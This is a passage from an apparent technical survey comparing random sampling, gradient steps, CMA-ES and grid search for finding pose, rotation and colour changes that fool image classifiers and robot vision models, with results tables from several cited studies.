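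They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, with random camera and lighting settings. Ten numbers described the camera: three each for its position, the point it faced and its upward direction, and one for its field of view. The ranges kept every object in the frame. A ResNet18 network classified 75% of new images of the training objects correctly, so a random draw fooled it 25% of the time. Choosing among 11 labels is easier than classifying ImageNet, but the much lower error rate fits the idea that unfamiliar poses caused many of Inception-v3's failures.

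Madan and colleagues found no region of camera settings where the errors were concentrated. They then used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES to search for errors close to images that the networks classified correctly. CMA-ES draws a batch of settings around the current one and ranks them by the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It then moves towards the settings with the lowest probabilities and adjusts the spread of the next batch to favour directions that worked. The search stopped at the first error or after 15 rounds.

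| Network | Images with a nearby error | Average change in camera settings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83% of the range |
| Network designed to resist shifts | 53% | 2.22% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 85% | 1.34% |

Changes of under 2% are too small to turn an ordinary view into a strange one. But some of the original images may already have been difficult. Madan and colleagues gave every object the same plain surface, and the vision transformer misclassified about 40% of random images before any search.

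### Narrower ranges and real objects

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) returned to ImageNet classifiers but restricted the camera so that people could still recognise the objects. They allowed any yaw but limited pitch to between −30 and 30 degrees and roll to between 20 and 160 degrees. They used a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's appearance from pictures taken at known positions and can then produce new views of it.

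For 100 objects, random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 53.98% of the time, compared with 19.28% for ordinary views. Rotating the camera alone fooled it 51.68% of the time, and moving the camera alone did so 38.08% of the time. Alcorn and colleagues found 97%, and the narrower range of viewpoints here may explain much of the difference, although the objects and networks also differed.

ViewFool learns a bell-shaped distribution of harmful viewpoints from the model's answers instead of drawing viewpoints uniformly. The viewpoint at its centre fooled ResNet-50 on 98% of objects. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that a distribution with a single peak can't represent several separate groups of harmful viewpoints. Uniform draws don't have this limitation.

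Dong and colleagues also filmed eight real objects from close to the viewpoints they had found. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe. The eighth was an orange, which looks much the same from all sides, and ResNet-50 classified it correctly in every frame.

### Vision-language and robot models

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends pose search to single photographs. The program cuts out the object, estimates its three-dimensional shape, changes its pose and size, and blends it back into the scene. Six numbers control the change: three angles, two offsets and a scale. CMA-ES searches for harmful poses, while a second network scores how natural each picture looks.

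In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They used three angles to rotate important objects in a simulated scene to any orientation, and counted how often the robot failed its task. The table compares error or failure rates for the three projects.

| Project | Model | Original pose | Random pose | Optimised pose |
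|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 19.3% | 54.0% | 98% |
| Dong and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 20.7% | 47.5% | 92% |
| Ruan and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Ruan and colleagues | GPT-4o, answering questions | 24.6% | 43.7% | 49.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% |

The comparison between the last two columns understates random search. The random figures are averages over single draws, while the optimised poses took up to 500 trials in Liu and colleagues' tests and 5,000 in Dong and colleagues'. None of the three groups tried an equal number of random poses and kept the worst. If every object had the average p of 0.54 for ResNet-50, at least one of four random viewpoints would fool the model on 95.5% of objects. Variation between objects would lower that figure, but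 the rate for repeated draws could still be far above 54%.

Random poses caused most of the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy. Optimising the poses added only six percentage points to the drop, partly because Ruan and colleagues searched for poses that a different model misclassified and then tested them on GPT-4o. Some of the errors may also come from the image editing. When they recreated optimised poses with 12 real objects, OpenCLIP classified 51.3% of the video frames correctly, but none of the edited pictures.

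Optimisation mattered much more for π0.5, the most reliable of the four robot models in unchanged scenes. On tasks that depend on the arrangement of objects, it failed 18% of the time with random orientations and 98% with optimised ones. When Liu and colleagues drew orientations from a distribution ten times as wide as the optimised one, the failure rate fell back to 18%. The most harmful orientations therefore seem to occupy only a small part of the attack space. An object on its side may be harder to grip, so not every failure is a recognition error.

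Moving the camera avoids that problem, because the objects stay in place. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark for robot models, in which changing the camera viewpoint cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%.

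## Random sampling compared with following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient of the loss in small steps instead of sampling angles and hues at random. Such first-order attacks are the standard method for pixel noise. But for rotations and translations, Engstrom and colleagues found that ten random draws lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on every network where they compared the two.

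### The gradient of an angle or a hue

If L is the loss and φ the angle, the chain rule of calculus gives

dL/dφ = the sum over all pixels i of (∂L/∂x'ᵢ) × (dx'ᵢ/dφ).

The first factor is the effect of pixel i on the loss, which the attacker computes by backpropagation. The second is the rate at which the pixel's value changes as the picture turns.

Bilinear interpolation makes the second factor easy to calculate. Suppose again that a new pixel comes from a point between four old pixels A, B, C and D, a fraction t of the way down. As that point moves to the right, the new pixel's value changes at the rate

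(1 − t)(B − A) + t(D − C).

A similar formula covers vertical movement, and geometry gives the distance the point moves per degree.

The formula uses only four neighbouring pixels, so it holds only while the point stays between them. One degree of rotation moves a point at the edge of a CIFAR-10 picture, 16 pixels from the centre, by about 0.28 pixels. A point at the edge of an ImageNet picture, 150 pixels from the centre, moves about 2.6 pixels per degree, so its neighbours change roughly every 0.4 degrees. The gradient therefore contains little information about a rotation of 10 or 20 degrees.

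A hue shift changes only one of a pixel's three colour levels at a time. For a violet pixel with red 0.5, green 0.2 and blue 0.8, a small positive shift raises red. Red takes a sixth of the colour wheel to go from 0.2 to 0.8, so it rises at a rate of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 per full turn. When red reaches 0.8, it stops rising and blue starts to fall, so their derivatives jump. Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), encountered similar jumps when converting colours to hue, saturation and value, and replaced the conversion with an approximation.

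### A loss curve with two peaks

Suppose a model chooses between two labels, so it is wrong whenever its loss is above ln 2, or about 0.7. The attacker may rotate a picture by −30 to 30 degrees, and the loss varies with the angle as follows:

- From −30 to −20 degrees, it stays at 0.1.
- From −20 to −10 degrees, it climbs to a low peak of 0.5. It then falls back to 0.1 at 5 degrees.
- From 5 to 15 degrees, it climbs to a high peak of 2.1. It then falls back to 0.1 at 25 degrees.
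- From 25 to 30 degrees, it stays at 0.1.

The model is wrong only between about 8 and 22 degrees.

A gradient attack that starts at −16 degrees and moves half a degree at a time reaches the low peak after 12 steps. It spends the other 188 steps going back and forth around −10 degrees, where the model is still right. If it starts at −25 degrees, it never moves, because the curve is flat there.

Ten random draws might be −27, 3, −12, 24, −5, 11, −19, 28, −1 and 18 degrees. The sixth draw, 11 degrees, has a loss of 1.3 and the tenth, 18 degrees, has a loss of 1.5, so both fool the model.

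The gradient leads to the high peak only from starting points between 5 and 25 degrees, a third of the range. A single random draw fools the model 23% of the time, because the errors cover 14 of the 60 degrees. Two hundred gradient steps therefore raise the chance of success from 23% to 33%, while ten random draws raise it to 93%.

### Two hundred steps against ten draws

Engstrom and colleagues started each gradient run from a random rotation and shift and took steps of 1% of each parameter's range. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

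| Network | One random draw | 200 gradient steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| MNIST, trained against pixel noise | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel noise | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

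On CIFAR-10, the grid lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 90 points. Worst-of-10 achieved 81% of that drop and the gradient attack 33%. The gradient attack also took far more computation than worst-of-10, because each of its 200 steps runs the model forwards and then backwards. If the two passes take about the same time, the 200 steps equal 400 queries, or half the grid.

On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, following the gradient for 200 steps from a random draw left accuracy about the same as the single draw alone. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly higher after the steps, possibly because a step that raises the loss can also turn a wrong answer back into a right one. The steps did help on the other three networks, most of all on the CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise, possibly because such training makes the loss change more smoothly with the angle. Ten random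 draws still lowered accuracy more.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and horizontal shift, and their plots suggest why following the gradient fails. For the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images they plotted, the loss had many local peaks, many of them low. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where a gradient attack has no slope to follow.

With pixel noise, by contrast, earlier researchers had found that gradient runs from different starting points end at similarly high losses, so it hardly matters which local peak a run reaches. The difference is probably due in part to the number of parameters. A point is a local peak only if the loss falls in every direction. With 3,072 pixel values, the loss usually still rises in some direction, but with one angle and two offsets there are far fewer directions in which it could rise.

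### Would more restarts help?

Restarting from many random points would help, but it would take a lot of computation. In the two-peak example, ten gradient runs find the high peak with probability 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98%, compared with 93% for ten plain draws. If the attack keeps the worst picture it has seen, ten restarts do at least as well as worst-of-10 on the same starting points, because those points are themselves random draws. However, ten runs of 200 steps take as much computation as about 4,000 queries, five times the full grid.

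Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found the same weakness but didn't test large numbers of restarts. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 91.83% accuracy on unchanged pictures, 89.87% under the gradient attack and 69.74% under the grid. With the gradient attack alone, the drop in accuracy from rotations and shifts would seem to be about 2 points instead of 22.

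This test may exaggerate the gradient attack's weakness for two reasons. The network had trained against the same kind of attack, so it may have been especially resistant to it. The attack may also have been very short. In training, Yang and colleagues used five steps of 0.3 degrees and 0.03 pixels, which can turn a picture only about 1.5 degrees from its random start. If they used the same settings in the test, the attack was little more than one random draw.

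Gradient steps were more useful for training than for testing. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the model's output, training on gradient steps gave 77.80% accuracy under the grid attack, compared with 75.90% for training on the worst of ten random draws. Without the penalty, random draws did slightly better, at 71.17% compared with 69.74% for gradient steps.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that gradient attacks do poorly on geometric changes. Instead of adding restarts, it introduces GeoRobust, which repeatedly divides the attack space into smaller cells and queries the model in them. GeoRobust relies on a limit to how fast the model's output can change. For example, if the loss is 0.2 at the centre of a cell and can change by at most 0.5 per degree, it can't exceed 0.7 within one degree of the centre.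 The search can then concentrate on cells that might still contain a higher loss. GeoRobust needs no gradient and took seconds per ImageNet picture on a ResNet50.

### Gradients for targeted poses

The best evidence for following the gradient comes from Alcorn and colleagues, who tried to make Inception-v3 assign a chosen wrong label to a 3D object. They compared their depth-constrained random search with two gradient attacks. All three started from the best of an initial set of random poses and ran for 100 iterations.

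| Search | Median success rate | Typical highest probability of the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-constrained random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient from finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The finite-difference method estimates a slope from two queries. For a parameter w, it uses

[L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001.

Estimating the gradient by finite differences needs the model's scores but not its weights. Alcorn and colleagues described each of the three angles by its sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are treated as close together. With the three position values, this makes nine parameters and, at two queries per parameter, 18 queries per step.

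The comparison therefore gave the gradient many more queries, 1,800 in 100 steps against 100 for random search. Including the 300 initial poses, five complete random searches would use about 2,000 queries and one gradient run about 2,100. If random search has a 78% chance of success for a given object and label, at least one of five searches would succeed more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.22^5). So the 92% doesn't show that gradients use queries more efficiently. They might do so for rarer labels, but Alcorn and colleagues chose the 50 wrong labels that random search had found most often for each object.

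The differentiable renderer did worst, even though it calculates a gradient directly. In an ordinary renderer, a pixel's colour jumps when the edge of an object crosses it, and a jump has no useful derivative. The differentiable version replaces the jump with a gradual blend, so its gradient is an approximation. Alcorn and colleagues found this gradient surprisingly noisy. Splitting each change of pose into 50 successive rotations improved their results, but random search still did much better.

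They also warned against comparing the 32% directly with the other two figures, because the second renderer produced lower-quality pictures and they had to match its lighting by eye. They still believed that finite differences gave the more stable and informative gradients.

### Gradient steps on several changes at once

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, followed the gradient for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The hue could move anywhere on the colour wheel, but they limited rotation to 10 degrees either way and kept the other changes fairly mild. For each parameter δ, the attack starts at a random value and repeats the step

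δ ← δ + α × sign(∂L/∂δ),

moving δ back to the nearest limit if it leaves its range. The sign is +1 or −1, so even a gentle slope produces a full step of size α.

Each step in this attack covers at least an eighth of the parameter's range, compared with 1% in the attack of Engstrom and colleagues. Steps this large can jump over a narrow peak and the dip behind it. The large-step attack also checks the label after each step and stops at the first error, so it works partly as a coarse search along the range.

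The order of the changes matters too, and five changes have 120 possible orders. The attack gives every change a weight for each place in the order, adjusts the weights with the gradient and picks the best order. Choosing the order this way lowered a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 44.2%, while random orders lowered it to 59.7%. On ImageNet, changing hue alone lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%, and all five changes together lowered it to about 21%.

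Having more parameters did not always favour following the gradient. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all five parameters at once instead of one after another, the success rate on the standard CIFAR-10 network fell from about 54% to 31%. They suggested that the search was harder with more parameters.

Hsiung and colleagues' attack beat a grid search using five restarts and ten steps for each of five parameters, or 250 steps in total. A grid with only five values per parameter has 5^5 = 3,125 points. But a grid is a weak baseline here, because all those points include only five different hues. The comparison left out random sampling, which would try a new hue with every draw.

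Older results suggest that random sampling might have done well. Hosseini and Poovendran's random search changed only hue and saturation, yet it reduced accuracy to 5.7% on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 8.4% on one trained against pixel noise. The five-part gradient attack reduced accuracy to 44.2% on a standard network and 21.3% on one trained against pixel noise. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the networks had different designs and the random search could change saturation much more and make up to 1,000 queries. Still, both attacks could use every hue, and the gradient attack may have missed many of the harmful ones.

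### Colour mappings with thousands of numbers

Gradients are more useful when a colour change has too many parameters to sample. Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv attack replaces every colour c in a picture with a colour f(c). Pixels that share a colour still match afterwards, but red and blue can change in different ways.

The attack stores f as a three-dimensional lattice of colours. In red, green and blue, the lattice has 25 × 25 × 25 points with three numbers each, 46,875 in total. In CIELUV, a colour space in which distances better match the differences people see, it has 16 × 32 × 32 points and 49,152 numbers. For a colour between lattice points, f takes a weighted average of the values at the eight points around it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so at most 8,192 lattice points can affect it, which is still far too many to search at random.

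The colour-changing attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* takes 300 gradient steps and keeps the best result. It can't change any red, green or blue level by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty discourages it from moving similar colours in different directions. The paper reports that the attack cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9% when colours were represented as red, green and blue, and to 3.0% when they were represented in CIELUV. Converting pictures to greyscale first didn't help defend the network, because the attack can also change brightness.

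Random draws have the same problem here as with a separate displacement for every pixel. Independent values would break the smoothness rule, and probably few smooth mappings within such tight limits would fool the model. A random hue shift works with only one number partly because the shift can be very large. One such shift raised the green level of the violet pixel by 0.6, six times ReColorAdv's limit. With more parameters, an attacker can use gradients to find a much smaller colour change that still fools the model.

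Other attacks lie between these two extremes. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes Adversarial Colour Enhancement, which divides the range of colour levels into K pieces and uses the gradient to adjust the slope of a colour curve in each. *ALA* (2022) applies a similar curve to lightness and argues that this attack is more efficient than search-based attacks such as ColorFool because the curve is differentiable. Differentiability isn't enough by itself, since the rotations used by Engstrom and colleagues were differentiable too.

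Attacks with few parameters can also use gradients. *Almost for Free* (2026) fits a convolutional filter, a small grid of numbers that combines each pixel with its neighbours, and adds the filtered picture to the original. The search starts from random values and follows the gradient. The added pattern grows in proportion to the filter's numbers, which may give a smoother loss than rotating a picture does.

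### A check on gradient attacks

If random search beats a gradient attack in the same attack space without using more computation, the gradient attack is probably failing, and the accuracy left after it is a poor measure of robustness. An evaluator can run both attacks and count a picture as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under both. They can also compare the gradient attack with its own random starting points. That comparison would have exposed the problem on CIFAR-10, where 200 gradient steps left accuracy no lower than a single random draw.

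When a gradient attack does worse than random sampling, the cause may be low peaks in the loss, badly chosen steps, a programming error or a defence that makes gradients unreliable. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that defences that transform each input at random made gradient estimates vary so much that attacks were weak. A better attack showed that the apparent robustness was not real. For pixel noise, the step-by-step random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues can serve as a check on gradient attacks, since it doesn't use gradients.

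Passing the check is weak evidence that an attack finds most errors. On the standard MNIST network, the gradient attack and worst-of-10 random sampling gave fairly similar results, but both missed most of the errors that grid search found.

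## How the number of parameters limits random search

In an attack space with three parameters, ten random draws were a stronger attack than 200 gradient steps. Each extra parameter can make adversarial settings rarer, and with a dozen parameters random search may need anywhere from one query to millions. The number of queries depends on p, the fraction of settings that are adversarial, which doesn't always shrink as parameters are added.

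### How quickly the odds fall

Suppose a model fails on a picture only when every parameter lies in its own harmful interval, and each interval covers a share s of that parameter's range. A uniform draw lands in any one interval with probability s. The attacker draws the d parameters independently, so the draw lands in all the intervals at once with probability

p = s^d.

The formula for k independent draws then gives the number needed for a 95% chance of success.

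| Parameters d | p if s = 0.3 | Draws needed | p if s = 0.9 | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 32 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 110 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.00073 | 4,100 | 0.53 | 4 |
| 13 | 0.00000016 | 19 million | 0.25 | 11 |
| 69 | about 10^−36 | about 4 × 10^36 | 0.0007 | 4,300 |

At s = 0.3, each extra parameter multiplies the number of draws by about 3.3. At s = 0.9, the factor is only about 1.1 once p is small, so even 69 parameters are manageable.

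A grid has the same problem. An attacker needs four evenly spaced values per parameter to be sure of hitting an interval that covers 30% of the range, wherever it lies. That makes 64 grid points for three parameters, 4,096 for six and 67 million for 13. The grid needs fewer tries than random search at three parameters, about as many at six and more at 13, although it guarantees success and the random draws succeed only 95% of the time.

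The rule p = s^d assumes that the model fails only when all the parameters are harmful together. If one harmful parameter is enough, a draw fails to fool the model only when it misses every interval, so

p = 1 − (1 − s)^d.

With s = 0.3 and six parameters, p is then 88%, and adding parameters helps the attacker. A similar effect may explain why random search lowered a face detector's accuracy much more when Volpi and Murino used longer chains of edits.

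### Parameters that don't matter

Some parameters may have almost no effect on the model's answer. If only m of the d parameters matter, the others can take any value and p = s^m. For example, if s = 0.3 and only two of 13 parameters matter, the attacker needs 32 draws instead of 19 million.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, studied this effect in a different problem, choosing settings for training a neural network, such as the learning rate. They varied seven settings on eight image datasets and found that only one to four of them mattered much for any one dataset. Eight random trials did as well as or better than earlier grid searches that used about 100 trials on average.

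The grids wasted most of their trials on settings that made no difference. If only one of two parameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it in nine trials, while nine random draws test nine. Likewise, a grid with four values for each of 13 parameters has 67 million points but only 16 combinations of values for any two parameters.

An attacker who knew which parameters mattered could use a grid that varied only those. But Bergstra and Bengio found that the hyperparameters that mattered differed between image datasets, and the parameters that fool a classifier may likewise differ between images. Random draws cover every small group of parameters reasonably well, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a group in advance.

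They also simulated the search for a hidden box that filled 1% of a space with three or five parameters. When the box was much longer in some directions than others, so that some parameters hardly mattered, no grid did nearly as well as random draws. A Sobol sequence, which spreads its points more evenly than chance does, beat random draws by a few percentage points. An attacker could use such a sequence without making more queries.

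Attack success can differ a lot between two spaces with nearly the same number of parameters. When Madan and colleagues searched ten camera parameters, they found a nearby error for 71% of the images that ResNet18 had classified correctly. When they searched 11 parameters of a light, they found one for only 42%, and the average change was larger, at 6.52% of the range compared with 1.83% for the camera. One extra parameter can't explain that difference, so the network must have been much more sensitive to changes in the camera.

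### Why a small attack space isn't enough

The number of parameters doesn't limit random search if most of the space fools the model. Alcorn and colleagues' pose space has six parameters, and about 97% of it fooled the classifier on the median object, so one random draw was usually enough. One draw would also usually be enough with 60 parameters if the same fraction of the space fooled the classifier.

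The opposite also happens, and a space with very few parameters may contain no errors at all. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed this for classifiers with two labels. Their attacker may add only combinations of k fixed patterns to a picture, up to a limit on the total L2 size. They proved lower bounds on the attacker's success that depend on two quantities:

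- The margin is the model's output divided by the length of its gradient, which roughly measures how far the picture is from the other label.
- The alignment is the share of the gradient's length that lies along directions the attacker can use.

If all the patterns are at right angles to the gradient, adding a little of them does not bring the picture closer to the other label. For k patterns chosen at random among D pixel values, the alignment with the gradient is typically about √(k/D). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so three random patterns give √(3/3,072), or 1/32. Noise made from these patterns would have to be about 32 times as strong as noise along the gradient to have the same effect.

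A rotation with a shift also has three parameters, yet it fools many networks. It must succeed partly because it changes the picture a lot in ways that affect the model's answer, not just because it has few parameters. The analysis doesn't apply to it directly, since a large rotation doesn't add a fixed pattern to the picture.

### Six searches with 13 to 69 parameters

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, compared random sampling with other searches in larger attack spaces. They wrote programs that turn a list of parameters into a picture and its correct answer, so nobody has to label the pictures. The parameters control such things as the layout of a room, the lighting and the shapes of objects.

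Nugent and Deng trained five networks for each of three tasks: marking the pixels of a chair, predicting which way each part of a wavy surface faces, and locating a person's joints. They trained the networks on uniformly drawn scenes with the Muon algorithm. They then gave each of six search methods a million queries per network to find the scene with the largest error. The table gives averages over the five networks.

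| Task | Parameters | Median error | Largest error, uniform sampling | Largest error, all six searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair in a simple room | 13 | 0.0000055 | 0.567 | 4.71 |
| Wavy surface | 25 | 0.89° | 8.22° | 43.4° |
| Person's joints | 49 | 16 mm | 198 mm | 742 mm |
| Chairs in a full room | 69 | 0.000019 | 0.028 | 1.91 |

The errors for chairs are the average cross-entropy loss per pixel. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 57% at every pixel has a loss of 0.567, and one that gives it 0.9% has a loss of 4.71. In the simple room, uniform sampling found scenes where the network's predictions were uncertain, while the best search found scenes where they were confidently wrong at nearly every pixel.

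The gap between the best search and uniform sampling varies irregularly with the number of parameters. With 13 parameters, the best search found an error 8 times as large as uniform sampling did. The ratio was 5 with 25 parameters, 4 with 49 and 68 with 69. The tasks and units differ, so these ratios can't isolate the effect of dimension. But they fit the idea that some parameters matter much more than others, and that the total number is only a crude guide to the size of the gap.

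Besides uniform sampling, the six methods included:

- CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Madan and colleagues used;
- differential evolution and a genetic algorithm, which also alter and combine the best settings so far;
- TuRBO, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and searches near the best one;
- DIRECT-L, which repeatedly divides the space into smaller boxes and tests their centres.

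Nugent and Deng also trained networks in four other ways, which made 25 networks per task and 100 in total. They tested every network on the worst scenes found for the others and recorded which search method had found the most harmful scene for each network. CMA-ES found it for 45 networks, differential evolution for 23, TuRBO for 17 and the genetic algorithm for 15. Uniform sampling and DIRECT-L did not find it for any network.

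No method was best everywhere. CMA-ES found 24 of the 25 worst scenes in the full room but none of the 25 worst for the joints. DIRECT-L did worse than uniform sampling on all four tasks for the networks in the table. For the joints, for example, it reached 81 mm, compared with 198 mm for uniform sampling. Halving each of 25 ranges once produces about 34 million boxes, so a million queries can't search such a space systematically.

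Uniform sampling beat CMA-ES in one case, on networks that had trained against a weaker version of CMA-ES. In the simple room, it found an average error of 0.383, compared with 0.072 for CMA-ES and 0.161 for differential evolution. TuRBO found 1.71, so all three had missed much larger errors. Random draws are still a useful check on a more sophisticated search, particularly if the defender has prepared for that search.

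### Finding any error or the largest one

Nugent and Deng's test is harder than an ordinary attack because it requires finding the largest error. Uniform sampling found an error of 198 mm, where the median was 16 mm. That would be enough for an attack that only needs the network to be badly wrong, but sampling missed the largest error, which can take far more draws to find.

Let p(t) be the share of the attack space where the loss is above t. Replacing p with p(t) in the usual formula gives the chance of finding such a point. As the attacker raises t, p(t) shrinks, and it can shrink extremely fast near the highest loss.

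Close to the top of a smooth peak, the loss usually falls with the square of the distance r from the peak:

L ≈ W − c r²,

where W is the highest loss and c is a constant. The points with a loss within ε of W lie inside a ball of radius √(ε/c), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). To halve the remaining gap to W, random search therefore needs 2^(d/2) times as many draws. That factor is 2 for two parameters, about 90 for 13 and about 24 billion for 69.

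*Where World Models Break* (2026) searched 12,016 candidate inputs for ones on which a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, fails badly. With 64 queries, random search reached a fixed failure threshold in 10.9% of runs, compared with 40.6% and 54.7% for two searches that used earlier results. If every draw had the same chance of success, p, then p would be about 0.18%, and reaching the threshold in 95% of runs would take roughly 1,660 draws per run.

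The average best scores hardly differed, at 1.512 for random search and 1.547 and 1.572 for the others. Only a few candidates reached the threshold of 1.60, so a small advantage in score made a large difference to the success rate.

Nugent and Deng proved that uniform sampling with unlimited queries gets arbitrarily close to the largest loss, provided the model's loss changes continuously within each of a finite number of regions. They also proved that no fixed number of queries is always enough, because for any search there can be a model with no loss at the tested points and a large loss somewhere between them. A search that has stopped improving may therefore not have found the worst case.

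### How CMA-ES uses earlier draws

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It draws random settings too, but it changes where it draws them after each batch. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the formula for a new draw:

x = m + σ N(0, C).

Here m is the centre of a cloud of settings, σ is the cloud's overall size, and N(0, C) is a random draw from a normal distribution. The matrix C sets the cloud's shape, including which parameters tend to change together. After ranking a batch by loss, CMA-ES moves the centre to a weighted average of the best settings, with higher-ranked settings weighted more. It then stretches the cloud in the directions that led to good settings and adjusts its size based on how the centre has been moving.

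Suppose the cloud is centred on a rotation of 5 degrees, and the three best draws, from best to third best, are 12, 14 and 9 degrees. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new centre is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 9 = 12 degrees. If the best draws also combined a clockwise turn with a shift to the left, the cloud would stretch along that combination, and the next batch would contain more pictures with both changes.

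CMA-ES can approach a tiny harmful region over many rounds, so it doesn't need to hit the region by luck. It only needs some draws to be slightly worse for the model than others.

Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate two groups of random points in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly, but unless the training set was very large, CMA-ES found an error close to nearly every correctly classified point. They also reported that the gradient attack used in earlier work on this problem succeeded only above about 60 dimensions, which is consistent with that attack's poor results on rotations.

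In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), CMA-ES searched over 1,600 pixel variables and fooled a traffic-sign classifier on every test image, ten from each class. Uniform random sampling over that many variables would have little chance of finding a rare error.

With only three parameters, guided search has less to gain over random search. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) reports searches for a rotation that restores a model's performance on a turned 3D object, which is a repair rather than an attack. In one test, random search scored 0.541 after 32 evaluations, 0.575 after 128 and 0.567 after 8,192, while gradient steps reached only 0.528 after 8,192. In a smaller test with 512 evaluations, CMA-ES scored 0.574, random search 0.522 and gradient steps 0.494, so the guidance in CMA-ES could still help.

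### Tests of SAM 3, SAM 3D Body and MoGe-2

Nugent and Deng also ran CMA-ES on three recent general-purpose models trained by other groups. SAM 3 marks the objects that match a text prompt, in this case "chair". SAM 3D Body estimates the position of a person's body, and MoGe-2 estimates the shape of a scene from one picture. Each search had a million queries, except on SAM 3D Body, where the limit was 100,000 because the model was slow to run.

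| Model | Task | Parameters | Median error | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | Chair in a simple room | 13 | 0.0017 | 2.98 |
| SAM 3 | Chairs in a full room | 69 | 0.0029 | 0.792 |
| MoGe-2 | Wavy surface | 25 | 18.9° | 69.8° |
| SAM 3D Body | Person's joints | 49 | 67.7 mm | 1,020 mm |

An average joint error of over a metre means the model got the person's pose completely wrong. For SAM 3, the largest errors were more than 270 times the median in both rooms. The models had never trained on these artificial scenes, which may explain why MoGe-2 was off by 18.9 degrees even on a typical surface. The MoGe-2 figures come from pictures 512 pixels wide. At the original 64 pixels, its largest error was 82.8 degrees.

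Nugent and Deng described the worst wavy surface and simple room as hard to make out, but the full room and the person looked easier. They didn't try uniform sampling on these models, so we can't tell from the results how many of the errors random search would have found.

### Parameters that change the picture abruptly

CMA-ES relies on similar settings producing similar losses. An early version of Nugent and Deng's rooms accidentally violated this assumption, because the program used a scrambling function to compute an object's colour from its position, size and angle. Moving a chair very slightly could turn it from brown to green.

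Suppose a brown chair against a brown wall fools the network. CMA-ES then draws more settings near that position, but the chair comes out green, blue or yellow and the network recognises it, so nothing in the batch shows that the first position was promising. Uniform sampling avoids this problem because p, the chance that a draw succeeds, depends only on the total volume of harmful settings, not on whether they lie next to each other.

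Nugent and Deng tested scenes found for one network on the others and discovered how much their searches had missed. The table gives the average largest error for networks trained against CMA-ES in the simple room.

| Version | Parameters | Searching each network separately | Adding scenes found for other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with scrambled colours | 11 | 1.13 | 3.11 |
| Final, with smoother controls | 13 | 1.77 | 2.16 |

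In the early version, the separate searches found just over a third of the error later shown to be possible. The final version controlled colour more directly and could change one object without swapping several others. It had two more parameters but was easier to search. The separate searches alone would have made the early networks look more robust than the final ones, although they were actually less robust.

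Some jumps are hard to avoid. In the full room, the program puts each object in the free space nearest its chosen position, so moving one object can make another jump across the floor. Attacks on photographs have jumps too. Changing the angle of a rotation changes the picture gradually, but switching a step in a chain of edits from sharpening to adding red changes it abruptly.

### How random search copes with thousands of pixel values

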